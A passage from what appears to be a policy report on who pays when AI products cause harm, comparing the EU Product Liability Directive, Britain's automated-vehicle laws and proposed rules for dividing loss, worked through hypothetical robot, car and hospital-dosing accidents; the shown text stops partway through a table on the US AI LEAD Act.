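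The developer then updates the model. Many other sensors send a zero when a reading has failed, and the old version kept stopping those robots unnecessarily. The new version ignores zeros and estimates the distance from neighbouring readings. It does better on every robot in the developer's tests, but none of them uses the Dutch robot's sensor. When the owner's foot comes within 20 centimetres of the Dutch robot, the driver correctly sends a zero, but the model ignores it, and the robot drives on and breaks her ankle.

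The robot is clearly a product. People are entitled to expect a laundry robot to stop for a foot, so a court could find it defective or presume a defect from an obvious malfunction. A broken ankle is a typical result of a robot failing to stop, so the court would also presume that the defect caused the injury. The robot maker could not argue that the defect arose after the sale, because it had agreed to let the developer update the model.

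| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under the Directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment and lost earnings | €65,000 | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | €14,000 | Yes, if national law compensates it |
| A vase that the robot knocked over | €1,000 | Yes |
| Damage to the robot | €3,000 | No, because it is the defective product |
| A laptop that she used only for work | €2,000 | No |
| An order lost by a company she owns | €15,000 | No, because only people can claim |

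She can recover up to €80,000 of the €100,000. Under the old rules, she would have had to cover the first €500 of the damage to the vase herself, but Januschewsky notes that this deduction is being removed.

The suppliers' liability depends on what each company had told the others:

| Facts | Robot maker | Model developer | Sensor firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer described the change, and the robot maker accepted it without a test | Liable | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
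| The developer changed the model without notice | Liable | Probably liable | Probably not liable |
| The developer described the change, but the driver's manual did not explain the zeros | Liable | Probably not liable | Probably liable |

In the first case, the robot maker knew how the driver used zeros and how the new model would treat them. It could have tested the driver and model together, so the defect lies in its own design. The developer's notice would help the developer prove this defence, but it is not decisive, because a warning cannot make a defective product safe.

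The defence is much weaker if the developer gave no notice of the change. The robot was safe when its maker designed it, and became dangerous because the developer changed a component on its own servers. The defence works best for parts that stay as they were when the manufacturer fitted them. A developer that can change its model in every robot should not be able to blame a design it has altered.

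The difference matters most to the owner if the robot maker goes bankrupt. If the developer is also liable, she can collect the full €80,000 from it. If only the robot maker is liable, she has no one else to claim from, however wealthy the suppliers are. Article 8 allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such victims but does not require them to.

### Recovering money from the suppliers

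Article 14 lets a company that has paid compensation claim from the other liable companies, but leaves the details to national law. Suppose the developer gave no notice, the robot maker pays the €80,000, and a court sets the developer's share at 40 per cent, or €32,000. If their contract caps the developer's liability at €20,000, the robot maker will probably recover only that and bear the other €60,000. Article 15 makes such caps ineffective against the injured person, but not between the companies.

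An integrator has no recourse against the maker of a defective software component if the maker was a microenterprise or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market and the integrator waived recourse in their contract. A small enterprise has, broadly, fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, including those of linked companies.

Suppose the manual for the driver software failed to explain the zeros, and a court sets the sensor firm's share at 25 per cent, or €20,000. If the robot maker has waived its right to recover from the sensor firm, it bears that amount too. The waiver covers the driver but not the physical sensor. It also does not bind the injured owner, who could still make the small sensor firm pay the full €80,000 and leave it to recover what it can from the robot maker.

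Lawmakers made the exception so that small software firms would be free to innovate, and because the integrator is liable to the victim anyway. But the exception gives a supplier less financial reason to write a complete manual. An integrator that agrees to a waiver should therefore ask for the assumptions of use in return, because it will pay if one is missing.

### Losses and companies outside the Directive

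Companies cannot claim for their own losses, and individuals cannot claim for property used only for work or for data used even partly for work. The Directive also excludes purely financial loss, as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy on their own. The mattress customer therefore cannot use it to recover her $900, and the nurse rejected by the screening tool cannot use it to claim for the lost interview. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents: a company that sells one under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. JPMorgan, for example, makes the client bear its agent's losses.

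A deployer that only uses somebody else's product is not liable either. If a care home buys the laundry robot and it hurts a resident, she can claim from the robot maker under the Directive but not from the home. Even if the home's staff had ignored a fault, the robot maker could not reduce her compensation for that reason under Article 13. The maker would have to seek a contribution from the home under national law.

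Some deployers, however, will count as manufacturers, because the definition includes a company that has a product designed or develops one for its own use. The mattress shop could be one because it had a consultancy put its agent together, but a shop that subscribes to a ready-made agent under the vendor's name probably would not be.

The Directive would also have done little to help the victims of the 2026 security tests. Most were organisations, and only natural persons can claim compensation under it. In addition, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and the developer of an unreleased research model would have a good chance of proving that.

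### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The proposal would have helped people with claims against deployers most. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

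Victims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend on contracts and national law. The mattress customer can still sue the shop under her contract of sale. The care-home resident has to prove that the home was careless and that this contributed to her injury. She gets none of the Directive's presumptions against the home, and her access to evidence depends on what her country's courts allow. National laws also differ on when a person who has lost only money can claim from a company she has no contract with.

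The European Parliament debated reviving the proposal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called its withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Jahangir (2026) observes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about harm that occurs before a product is released. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

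Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. But the 2022 text would have only partly helped claimants with emergent failures, because they would still have had to prove a company's fault before the court presumed causation, unless the company had refused to disclose evidence.

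## The company that answers for a self-driving car in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes one company answerable to the government for how a self-driving car drives, whoever made the parts. A 2018 law requires the car's insurer to compensate people the car injures, who do not have to prove that any company was at fault. The government has not yet authorised any car under the 2024 Act, so the two laws have not yet applied together to a real accident.

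### What the car and the company must show

The government may authorise a vehicle only if it passes the "self-driving test". The test requires that a feature of the vehicle can drive it safely and legally while nobody controls it or watches the road ready to intervene. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle passes, for example only on motorways.

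Every authorised vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), named in a public register. The ASDE is responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test, much as the holder of an aircraft's type certificate answers for the whole aircraft. The Act's definition of a vehicle's equipment includes software, as well as electronic equipment outside the vehicle that interacts with the vehicle. A carmaker acting as ASDE therefore answers for driving software it bought from another company, and probably for a map on somebody else's server.

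The ASDE could be the carmaker or the software company. The Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, left this flexibility when they designed the scheme. But Burges Salmon's *Automated vehicles* notes that they wanted the ASDE to be closely involved in assessing the vehicle's safety. That should rule out a company that only lends its name.

An authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The Department for Transport's call for evidence on the detailed rules, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), suggests how a company might prove this. Officials could look for criminal convictions, ask for audited accounts and require a documented safety management system. The company would need enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life and pay any penalties,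 so one in Character.AI's financial condition would struggle to qualify.

If nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns. One company can be both the ASDE and the operator.

### Sanctions and the duty of candour

| Sanction | What the government can do |
|---|---|
| Compliance notice | Order the ASDE to take steps against similar breaches |
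| Redress notice | Order it to put right, or pay for, harm to road users |
| Monetary penalty | Fine it, adding a daily sum if it continues to break a requirement |
| Change, suspension or withdrawal of the authorisation | Restrict or stop the car's use as a self-driving vehicle |

The government can use any of these if an authorised car, while driving itself, does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it. It does not have to show that the ASDE was careless. The ASDE avoids the notices and the fine if a licensed operator's breach was the only cause, but the 2024 Act makes no such exception for a supplier's mistake.

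The Law Commissions preferred these sanctions to relying only on prosecution, which can be slow, expensive and uncertain. The government has not yet set the maximum fine. The Department for Transport gives examples from other industries that range from a flat £2 million to 10 per cent of turnover.

Criminal law mainly enforces honesty about safety. An authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) commits an offence if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it must provide, unless it took all reasonable precautions. Individuals face up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the missing information would have warned of. Senior managers who consent to the offence are also guilty, as is the person the ASDE has nominated to be responsible for the information, unless that person took all reasonable precautions.

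These duties to provide information apply to ASDEs and operators, but not to their suppliers. If a map supplier conceals a weakness from the carmaker, the carmaker cannot report it and probably has a defence. However, anyone, including a supplier, who destroys safety information to keep it from the government commits an offence. The Act also creates inspectors who, like the NTSB, look for the causes of accidents without assigning blame. They can demand records from anyone, including suppliers.

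### What the person in the driving seat answers for

When the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through how the car drives, even if it speeds or runs a red light. The user-in-charge must still be licensed, sober and awake. *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* (McCormick, 2022) lists arranging insurance and checking loads among the remaining duties. Under the government's plans, the user-in-charge could use the car's built-in screen but not a phone.

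The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, illegal parking by someone who then leaves the car, or tampering that lets the feature run where the government has not authorised it.

The handover time therefore affects who gets the blame. A United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping requires at least 10 seconds, but the Act sets no figure. Too short a period could turn the person back into what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The Act reduces this risk by requiring rules under which the car must cope safely if the person doesn't respond. If the car fails to do so and an offence results, the person keeps the immunity.

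### Why the Law Commissions wanted one company

The Law Commissions began their review in 2018. They published three consultation papers, received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings before reporting in January 2022, according to IAAF's *Law Commission publishes report on autonomous vehicles* (2022). In the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, commissioner Nicholas Paines described the reforms as a chance to win public acceptance and "clarify legal liability".

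Naming one company lets the government act on a dangerous car without first working out whose component was responsible. After an emergent failure, working that out could take years, and every component may turn out to have met its specification. The ASDE also has a reason to test the components together, since it cannot escape a sanction by blaming a supplier.

But a company can accept responsibility for components it does not understand, as Boeing did with the 787's battery. The ASDE has to use its contracts to get test results and notice of changes from suppliers. A small software company acting as ASDE may find this difficult if its supplier is a large carmaker.

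### Compensation from the insurer first

The UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* deals with compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for deaths, injuries and most property damage, but not for damage to the vehicle. This applies even if the vehicle only partly caused the accident. The rule suits emergent failures because the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or identify the component that failed. The person in the driving seat can also claim.

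An injured person who was partly to blame receives less compensation. The insurer can refuse to pay an insured person if the accident resulted directly from that person making forbidden changes to the software or failing to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. It must still pay other victims, but may then recover the money from the insured person.

Once a court or an agreement has fixed the compensation, anyone else who was liable to the victim has the same liability to the insurer. The victim can still sue a supplier directly, but has little reason to.

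### One collision through both Acts

Suppose a carmaker is the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) for a car that uses another company's driving software and a third company's map. One morning a council paints a new give-way line at a junction. The map supplier has promised to publish changes within 24 hours, and that evening, before the deadline, its map still shows that the car has priority. The software follows the map unless the camera detects a line at least 40 metres ahead, and it treats closer detections as errors. The carmaker's camera detects lines from 30 metres, as its specification requires. The car drives across the line and hits a cyclist who has no lights.

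The person in the driving seat was reading the news on the car's screen and has committed no offence. The cyclist's losses are £500,000. A court reduces the compensation by 20 per cent because of the missing lights, and the insurer pays £400,000 before anyone has had to discuss the camera, the software or the map.

The government deals with the carmaker. Because failing to give way would be an offence for a human driver, the government can order the carmaker to fix the problem and suspend the self-driving feature in the meantime. The software company and the map supplier receive no notice, although inspectors may ask for their records.

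The suppliers' liability becomes important when the insurer tries to recover its £400,000. It has to prove what the cyclist would have had to prove against each company:

| What the court finds | Whom the insurer can claim from |
|---|---|
| The car as a whole was defective | The carmaker, even if it was careful |
| The software company carelessly failed to mention the 40-metre rule | The software company |
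| The council had announced the line weeks earlier, and the map supplier carelessly ignored the notice | The map supplier |
| No defect and no carelessness | Nobody; the insurer bears the loss |

More than one of the first three findings may apply. The carmaker is the easiest to sue, because Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products. The Act defines products as goods or electricity, so it may not cover software or map data supplied online. Claims against the software and map suppliers would probably depend on proving carelessness.

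In England, companies liable for the same injury are normally jointly and severally liable, so the insurer could collect the full £400,000 from any one of them. A liability cap in the suppliers' contracts would not limit the insurer's claim, because the insurer has the same claim as the cyclist.

The insurer may not try to recover a small loss. If the cyclist had only a sprained wrist and a bent wheel, and the claim came to £4,000, hiring experts to analyse the software would cost far more. The suppliers would then pay nothing and might never hear of the accident. Three hundred similar claims would total £1.2 million and give an insurer good reason to investigate, but only if it had enough data to recognise the pattern.

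### What insurers, manufacturers and critics want

The Law Commissions recommended a duty to give insurers the data they need to decide claims fairly. They also wanted companies to keep the data for 39 months, three months longer than the three years an injured person normally has to sue. The 2024 Act imposes neither duty but lets the government add both by regulation. The Department for Transport accepts the case for disclosure and is considering the 39-month period.

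Manufacturers generally support sharing data that settles who is liable, but want to keep the amount proportionate. Insurers also want data to set prices, and data on crashes between other vehicles that a self-driving car may have caused. Planned United Nations rules would preserve sensor data and the system's driving commands from around the time of a collision. In the cyclist's case, this data might show when the camera detected the line but not what the map contained. The insurer could therefore identify the carmaker's part more easily than the map supplier's.

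Before the Act passed, the MP Bill Esterson worried that injured people could find it hard to claim. The minister, Browne (2024), replied that the insurer has a duty to pay first. That addresses the concern about victims, but leaves insurers to prove the technical case. The law firm DAC Beachcroft urged the government to put safety first even if the rules are costly, because tightening them only after accidents would damage public confidence and raise costs for those who pay compensation.

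### How far the scheme has got

The government cannot authorise a car until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June, Lightwood (2026) opened a consultation on a draft and said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that Parliament would receive the final version in 2027. ITS UK, a transport-technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the whole scheme to be working in the second half of 2027, but the authorisation procedure needs its own consultation first.

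Robotaxis may carry passengers sooner, as companies testing in London hoped to start services in 2026 under a separate permit that can also cover trials. The government grants these permits but needs the agreement of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the authority should issue them itself. The committee also doubts that safety results from American cities will hold on London's roads. A permit does not make a company an ASDE. The 2018 Act as passed covers only vehicles that the government has listed as self-driving, so someone injured by an unlisted trial car would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

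### Could the scheme work for other AI products?

Some cars with advanced automation fall outside the scheme. Tesla's Autopilot and Uber's test car in Tempe both required the driver to watch the road, so neither would have passed the self-driving test. Their drivers would not have had immunity, and victims of their crashes could not have claimed under the 2018 Act.

Most other AI products lack the conditions that make the scheme work. The government can insist on an ASDE because nobody may use a car as a self-driving vehicle without authorisation. No authority has to approve the mattress shop's agent, so none can require a company to accept responsibility for it first. Motorists also had to buy insurance long before cars could drive themselves, and the 2018 Act built on that duty. The shop has no similar duty, and its insurer may exclude claims about AI.

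Driving is also a limited task with established rules. A regulator can tell that a car ran a red light without judging its software. No similar rules cover everything a customer might ask a shop's agent, so "the agent gave a bad answer" would be a much vaguer reason for a fine.

Governments could still adopt parts of the scheme separately. The EU's AI Act already makes one provider answer for a recruitment tool, without requiring insurance. The laundry robot is a better candidate for insurance because it has a limited task and causes physical injuries. If 100,000 robots caused ten injuries a year costing €80,000 each, claims would come to €8 per robot a year, before the insurer's costs.

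## Rules for dividing the loss, tested on one accident

After the British insurer pays the injured cyclist, the rule for dividing the loss determines how much each company ultimately bears. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several such rules for AI, and they are easiest to compare when applied to the same accident.

### A change from milligrams to micrograms

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant that sets the dose on infusion pumps, which makes the hospital both integrator and deployer. The assistant combines a drug database from one vendor with a model from another, whose developer has adapted the model to the database's format. The database lists one drug's hourly dose as 0.1, in milligrams. The database company then switches that field to micrograms, so the entry becomes 100. It emails the hospital and the model developer release notes explaining the change, but neither acts on them.

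The model still reads the entry as milligrams and sets the pump to 100 mg an hour, a thousand times the right dose. The syringe holds 5 mg, which should last 50 hours but runs out in three minutes. A nurse used to confirm every dose before the pump started, but the hospital has removed that step to save time. The patient suffers permanent brain damage, and the loss is $10 million.

Suppose also that a court would assign 50 per cent of the fault to the hospital for removing the last check, 30 per cent to the model developer for ignoring the notice, and 20 per cent to the database company for changing the unit without renaming the field.

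| Rule | Who pays | Who has most reason to prevent a repeat | If a party is insolvent and uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator pays all | Hospital $10m | Hospital | Hospital insolvent: the patient gets nothing |
| Joint and several liability, after recourse | Hospital $5m, developer $3m, database company $2m | All three, in proportion to their shares | Database company insolvent: hospital $6.25m, developer $3.75m |
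| Shares by fault only (several liability) | The same | The same | Database company insolvent: the patient loses $2m |
| Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply | Database company $10m | Database company | Database company insolvent: the patient gets nothing |
| Strict liability for the model developer | Developer $10m | Developer | Developer insolvent: the patient gets nothing |
| Presumption against a party that withholds records | Developer at least $3m, if it deleted its logs | Developer, but mainly to keep records | Depends on the rule for dividing the loss |
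| Pooled fund | Everyone who contributes to the fund | Nobody, unless contributions depend on safety | No effect while the fund has money |

### One payer or the whole chain

Making the hospital pay the whole loss is simple for the patient, who can easily identify the hospital. The hospital was also the only party that could test the database, the model and the pump together. But the vendors then lose nothing when their products work badly together, unless the hospital has negotiated the right to recover money from them, which a small clinic could rarely do.

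The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy group, wrote for state legislatures. It would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable when a court finds an advanced general-purpose model defective and each party's conduct was a legally sufficient cause of the harm. The bill would also void contracts that require others to cover the developer's liability. In its summary of a companion bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model.

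The hospital chose the vendors and could have checked their finances and insurance, while the patient had no say in the choice. This weighs against the usual objection to joint and several liability, that it is harsh on minor contributors, in this case the database company.

In this case, the model bill could miss the company whose change set off the accident, even though it is meant to cover the whole supply chain. Its joint liability covers developers, distributors and deployers of the AI model, and a company that only supplies drug data to the finished assistant seems to be none of these. The patient would have to sue the database company under existing law.

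### Finding fault in a combined system

Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris, proposes in a Mozilla-commissioned report on AI liability that companies along the supply chain share responsibility if a claimant can show fault. Courts would ease or shift the burden of proof and give claimants better access to evidence. Stricter rules would apply in some cases.

Easier access to evidence may still not help the patient because, as in the mattress case, the evidence may not show that anyone was careless. The database company gave notice, the model had worked for years, and the hospital had never seen a wrong dose.

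Fraser and Suzor's *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) bases its answer on system safety, the approach behind Leveson's work. It treats a hazard as a set of technical and social conditions rather than one wrong output with one technical cause. Nobody could have predicted that this patient would get 100 mg an hour, but a database company can foresee that some customers' software will miss a change of unit, a developer can foresee that its model will misread data in a new format, and a hospital can foresee that some wrong doses will get through if no nurse checks them. A court could then ask what care each party should have taken.

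This makes fault easier to find, and perhaps too easy. Almost any company can foresee that something will go wrong with a complex system, and after an accident the missing precaution looks obvious. Courts would still have to ask what the precaution would have cost and how likely the harm seemed beforehand.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides responsibility by layers of human choice. People choose what a model optimises for, how to train, deploy and monitor it, and what to ask it. Hilbert would grade each party by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the result was. The hospital deliberately removed the confirmation step, so it would rank high. The database company is harder to place, because the assistant looks up the company's data after training has ended.

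Hilbert responds to the objection that nobody intends an emergent failure by arguing that people rarely intend any harmful output. He says the relevant choices are those that made the output possible, including decisions to leave out safeguards. But he lists "who owes what share when many hands build one system" among the gaps in his approach.

### Charging whoever could have prevented it most cheaply

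The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in the 1960s and 1970s that losses should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. This gives that party a reason to take the precaution, so society doesn't pay for a more expensive one.

Suppose that without any precaution the assistant has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million injury through a mistake about units. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, and any one of these precautions would prevent it:

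| Party | Precaution | Cost | Its expected payment if the parties share by fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database company | Give the changed field a new name, so that old software stops instead of misreading it | $5,000 once | $20,000 a year |
| Model developer | Test the model against every database update | $45,000 a year | $30,000 a year |
| Hospital | Restore the confirmation step | $73,000 a year | $50,000 a year |

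The hospital's figure assumes 400 doses a day, 30 seconds of a nurse's time for each, and wages of $60 an hour.

If the hospital had to pay for the whole loss, it would restore the step, spending $73,000 a year to prevent something the database company could prevent for $5,000. Charging the database company would lead to the $5,000 fix. Dividing the loss by fault would too, because without the fix the database company would expect to pay $20,000 a year.

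Sharing works less well if the court decides that the release notes were an adequate warning. The database company then bears none of the fault. If the hospital bears 60 percent and the developer 40 percent, their expected payments are $60,000 and $40,000 a year. Each amount is less than that party's precautions would cost, so neither has a financial reason to act, and patients remain at risk. The hospital could still pay the database company $5,000 to rename the field, but only if it knew the field was the problem.

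Several American proposals on AI use Calabresi's idea. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, a 2025 article in the Journal of Tort Law, draws lessons from the law on component suppliers. It recommends considering the stage at which safety measures are most efficient, each party's expertise and role in the harm, the context of use, and whether a supplier should have foreseen the harm.

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, finds similar reasoning in a US Supreme Court case about turbines. The maker had sold them without the asbestos parts, which other companies supplied and which later made workers ill. The court held that the maker could still have a duty to warn of the combined product's danger, because it would often be better placed to do so than the parts makers. Sharkey suggests that a model developer might likewise have to warn or add safeguards after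 learning what customers are adding to its model. In the hospital's case, the developer had received the release notes, so it had reason to know of the danger.

A court has to compare these costs after the accident, when it knows which precaution would have worked. Beforehand, the database company might have had hundreds of fields and no idea which one a hospital's software would misread. The court could reduce the effect of hindsight by comparing general practices, such as renaming every field whose unit changes, instead of the single fix that would have prevented this accident. It should also count the other harm a precaution prevents. A nurse who checks every dose will catch many mistakes that have nothing to do with units, so the $73,000 buys more than the table shows.

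The rule also works badly when the cheapest avoider has few assets. A database company with $1 million in assets cannot lose more than that, however large the damages, so the patient would collect at most a tenth of the loss.

### Strict liability for the model developer

A strict rule would spare the patient from proving what went wrong inside the model. It would also give the developer a reason to test for changed units, which would protect every hospital that uses the model.

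The best-known objection to strict liability is that it discourages innovation. An essay in Lawfare, an online legal publication, answers that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system that does more good than harm should still be profitable. This reply is weaker for emergent failures because the developer would also pay for other parties' choices. The developer could add the expected $100,000 a year to each hospital's price. But a hospital that kept its confirmation step would then pay the same as one that removed it, unless the developer offered a discount for keeping the step and could check that it was still in place. Recourse against careless hospitals would also give them a reason to keep it.

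The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the companion bill, limits strict liability to disasters, such as a model killing at least 100 people, seriously injuring at least 500, or damaging more than $1 billion of property. The bill exempts independent deployers, integrators and suppliers of datasets, though other laws could still make them liable.

One injured patient falls far below these limits, but the bill adds up injuries from the same developer's models over twelve months. If the changed unit seriously injured 500 patients at many hospitals in a year, the developer would become strictly liable for all of them, while the bill would exempt the hospitals and the database company. The rule therefore puts the most liability on the developer when a widely used component from another company fails at many sites at once.

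### When the records are missing

Suppose the developer has deleted the log that showed how the model interpreted the number 100. The hospital's own software might have attached the wrong unit, and the patient cannot prove otherwise. Under several liability, she would lose the developer's $3 million share. A presumption against the developer would take the place of the missing proof.

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill takes this approach. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could draw an "adverse inference" from any that were missing. The duty covers only developers of advanced models, so it would not apply to the hospital, whose records of the pump settings might be just as important. The presumption in the EU's Product Liability Directive is broader because it can apply to any defendant that fails to disclose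 evidence.

A company may have deleted its records for an innocent reason, such as protecting patients' privacy. The bill partly deals with this by letting the court decide whether to draw the inference and by limiting it to matters the missing records would have covered. A developer can also keep the model version and settings without keeping patients' names.

The presumption makes companies honest only if it is severe enough. If the log showed that the developer knew about the change and released the model anyway, a court might raise the developer's share of the loss to 70 per cent. The developer would save $4 million by losing the log and accepting a presumption that costs it $3 million. To remove that incentive, the court has to be free to infer something at least as damaging as what the log might have shown.

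### A fund that pays first, and a register of who supplied what

Hilbert suggests borrowing from environmental and vaccine law. America's Superfund law of 1980 can make companies that polluted the same site jointly and severally liable for cleaning it up. Under the American vaccine programme, a small tax on each dose pays for a fund, and people with certain injuries can claim from it without proving that a manufacturer was at fault.

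A similar fund for dosing assistants would pay the patient even if all three parties were bankrupt. If 2,000 hospitals each faced the 1 per cent risk, the expected total would be 20 injuries and $200 million in claims a year. Each hospital and its vendors would split a contribution of $100,000 per assistant.

If all members contribute equally to the fund, a hospital gains almost nothing by being careful, because the cost of any accident it causes is spread across all of them. The fund could offer discounts for precautions, but a hospital would restore its confirmation step only if the discount exceeded $73,000. The fund could also recover money from careless companies after paying the victim, but it would then have to investigate fault and choose one of the other rules to divide the loss. A fund therefore solves the patient's problem more completely than the vendors'. It must also decide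 which accidents count as AI accidents, and this one began with an ordinary database.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, instead propose an official register that would tie every AI system and data asset to an identified person or company and attach legal terms that software checks each time the system acts. They argue that holding companies strictly liable for the AI agents they deploy would discourage deployment unless those companies had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

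A register would show the hospital at once who supplied the database and which version the assistant used. If the database's terms stated the unit and the software checked it, the assistant might have stopped before setting the pump. But someone would have to write that condition, as with an assumption of use in a safety manual. A register also does not determine anyone's share of the $10 million. Blycha and colleagues count participants who remain outside the system as one of its limits.

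### Dividing the loss by causal contribution

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a formula in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves together. It can also divide a loss. For each order in which the three lapses can be added one at a time, the formula assigns the whole loss to the party whose lapse completes the harm. A party's Shapley value is its average share across all the orders.

In the accident as described, the harm required all three lapses. The patient would have received the right dose if the database entry had not changed or the model had been updated, and a nurse would have noticed a dose a thousand times too high.

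Suppose instead that the pump accepts only a number and assumes milligrams unless a nurse selects another unit at the confirmation step. Suppose too that nurses select whatever unit the model displays. The database change plus either of the other lapses would then be enough to cause the accident. If only the model had been updated, the pump would still have read 100 as milligrams. If only the confirmation step had been kept, the nurse would have copied the wrong unit from the model.

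| Order in which the lapses are added | Completes the harm if all three are needed | Completes the harm if the database change plus either other lapse is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Database, model, hospital | Hospital | Model |
| Database, hospital, model | Model | Hospital |
| Model, database, hospital | Hospital | Database |
| Model, hospital, database | Database | Database |
| Hospital, database, model | Model | Database |
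| Hospital, model, database | Database | Database |

In the first version, each lapse completes the harm in two of the six orders, so each party bears a third of the loss. In the second, the database change completes the harm in four of the six orders, so the database company bears two thirds ($6.67 million) and the other two parties bear a sixth each ($1.67 million). Investigators could tell which version is true by rerunning the assistant with one lapse corrected at a time.

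The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in 2004, the degree of responsibility. A lapse's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that lapse alone. In an 11–0 vote, for example, five other voters would have to switch sides before one person's vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

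When all three lapses are needed, removing any one prevents the harm. So k is 0 for each of them and every party has a degree of 1. In the second version, the database change still has a degree of 1. The model's error has a degree of 1/2, because it becomes decisive only if the hospital keeps its confirmation step, and the same reasoning gives the hospital 1/2. These degrees add up to 3 and 2, since Chockler and Halpern did not design them as shares of a bill. Scaling them to $10 million gives a different division from Shapley's:

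| Method | Hospital | Model developer | Database company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, as assumed | $5m | $3m | $2m |
| Either formula, all three lapses needed | $3.33m | $3.33m | $3.33m |
| Shapley value, database change plus either other lapse | $1.67m | $1.67m | $6.67m |
| Scaled degree of responsibility, database change plus either other lapse | $2.5m | $2.5m | $5m |

Supporters of a formula can say that it makes the division predictable and gives the same answer whichever judge applies it. But under the formulas, the database company bears the same share whether it warned everyone or nobody, and the developer bears the same share whether it read the release notes and ignored them or never received them. The formulas also take no account of control, although only the hospital could restore the confirmation step.

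Chockler and Halpern's separate measure, the degree of blame, averages a party's degree of responsibility over all the situations it thought possible. Suppose the developer believed there was a 10 per cent chance that the unit had changed, and would have been fully responsible in that case and not at all otherwise. Its degree of blame is then 0.1. If it had read the notes, the figure would be 1. If a court used this measure alone, a developer could lower its blame by not reading the notes. The court could use the beliefs of a careful developer instead, but it would then have to decide the ordinary question of fault.

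The result also depends on whom the court includes. The pump was also necessary for the harm. If its manufacturer counted as a fourth contributor, each party's share in the first version would fall to $2.5 million. Neither formula excludes the manufacturer. The court would leave it out because it did nothing wrong, so someone has to judge fault before the calculation starts. A formula is more useful for checking a court's percentages than for setting them. For example, it gives a reason to question why a party whose lapse was needed in every version of events should bear only a fifth of the loss.

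### What Washington proposes

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He accused the laboratories of wanting an exemption. According to the article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, which is not immunity from injury claims. OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

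Relying on lawsuits still requires a rule about whom to sue. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would pay. In the dosing accident, that uncertainty would give the hospital and the developer a reason to blame each other.

A more detailed proposal in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced it in September 2025 (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, developers would be liable for defective designs and missing warnings.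 A deployer would be liable in the same way if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

The hospital's position would depend on whether removing the confirmation step was a substantial modification:

| Facts | Result under the AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|
| It was, and both parties contributed to the harm | The hospital and the developer can be jointly and severally liable |
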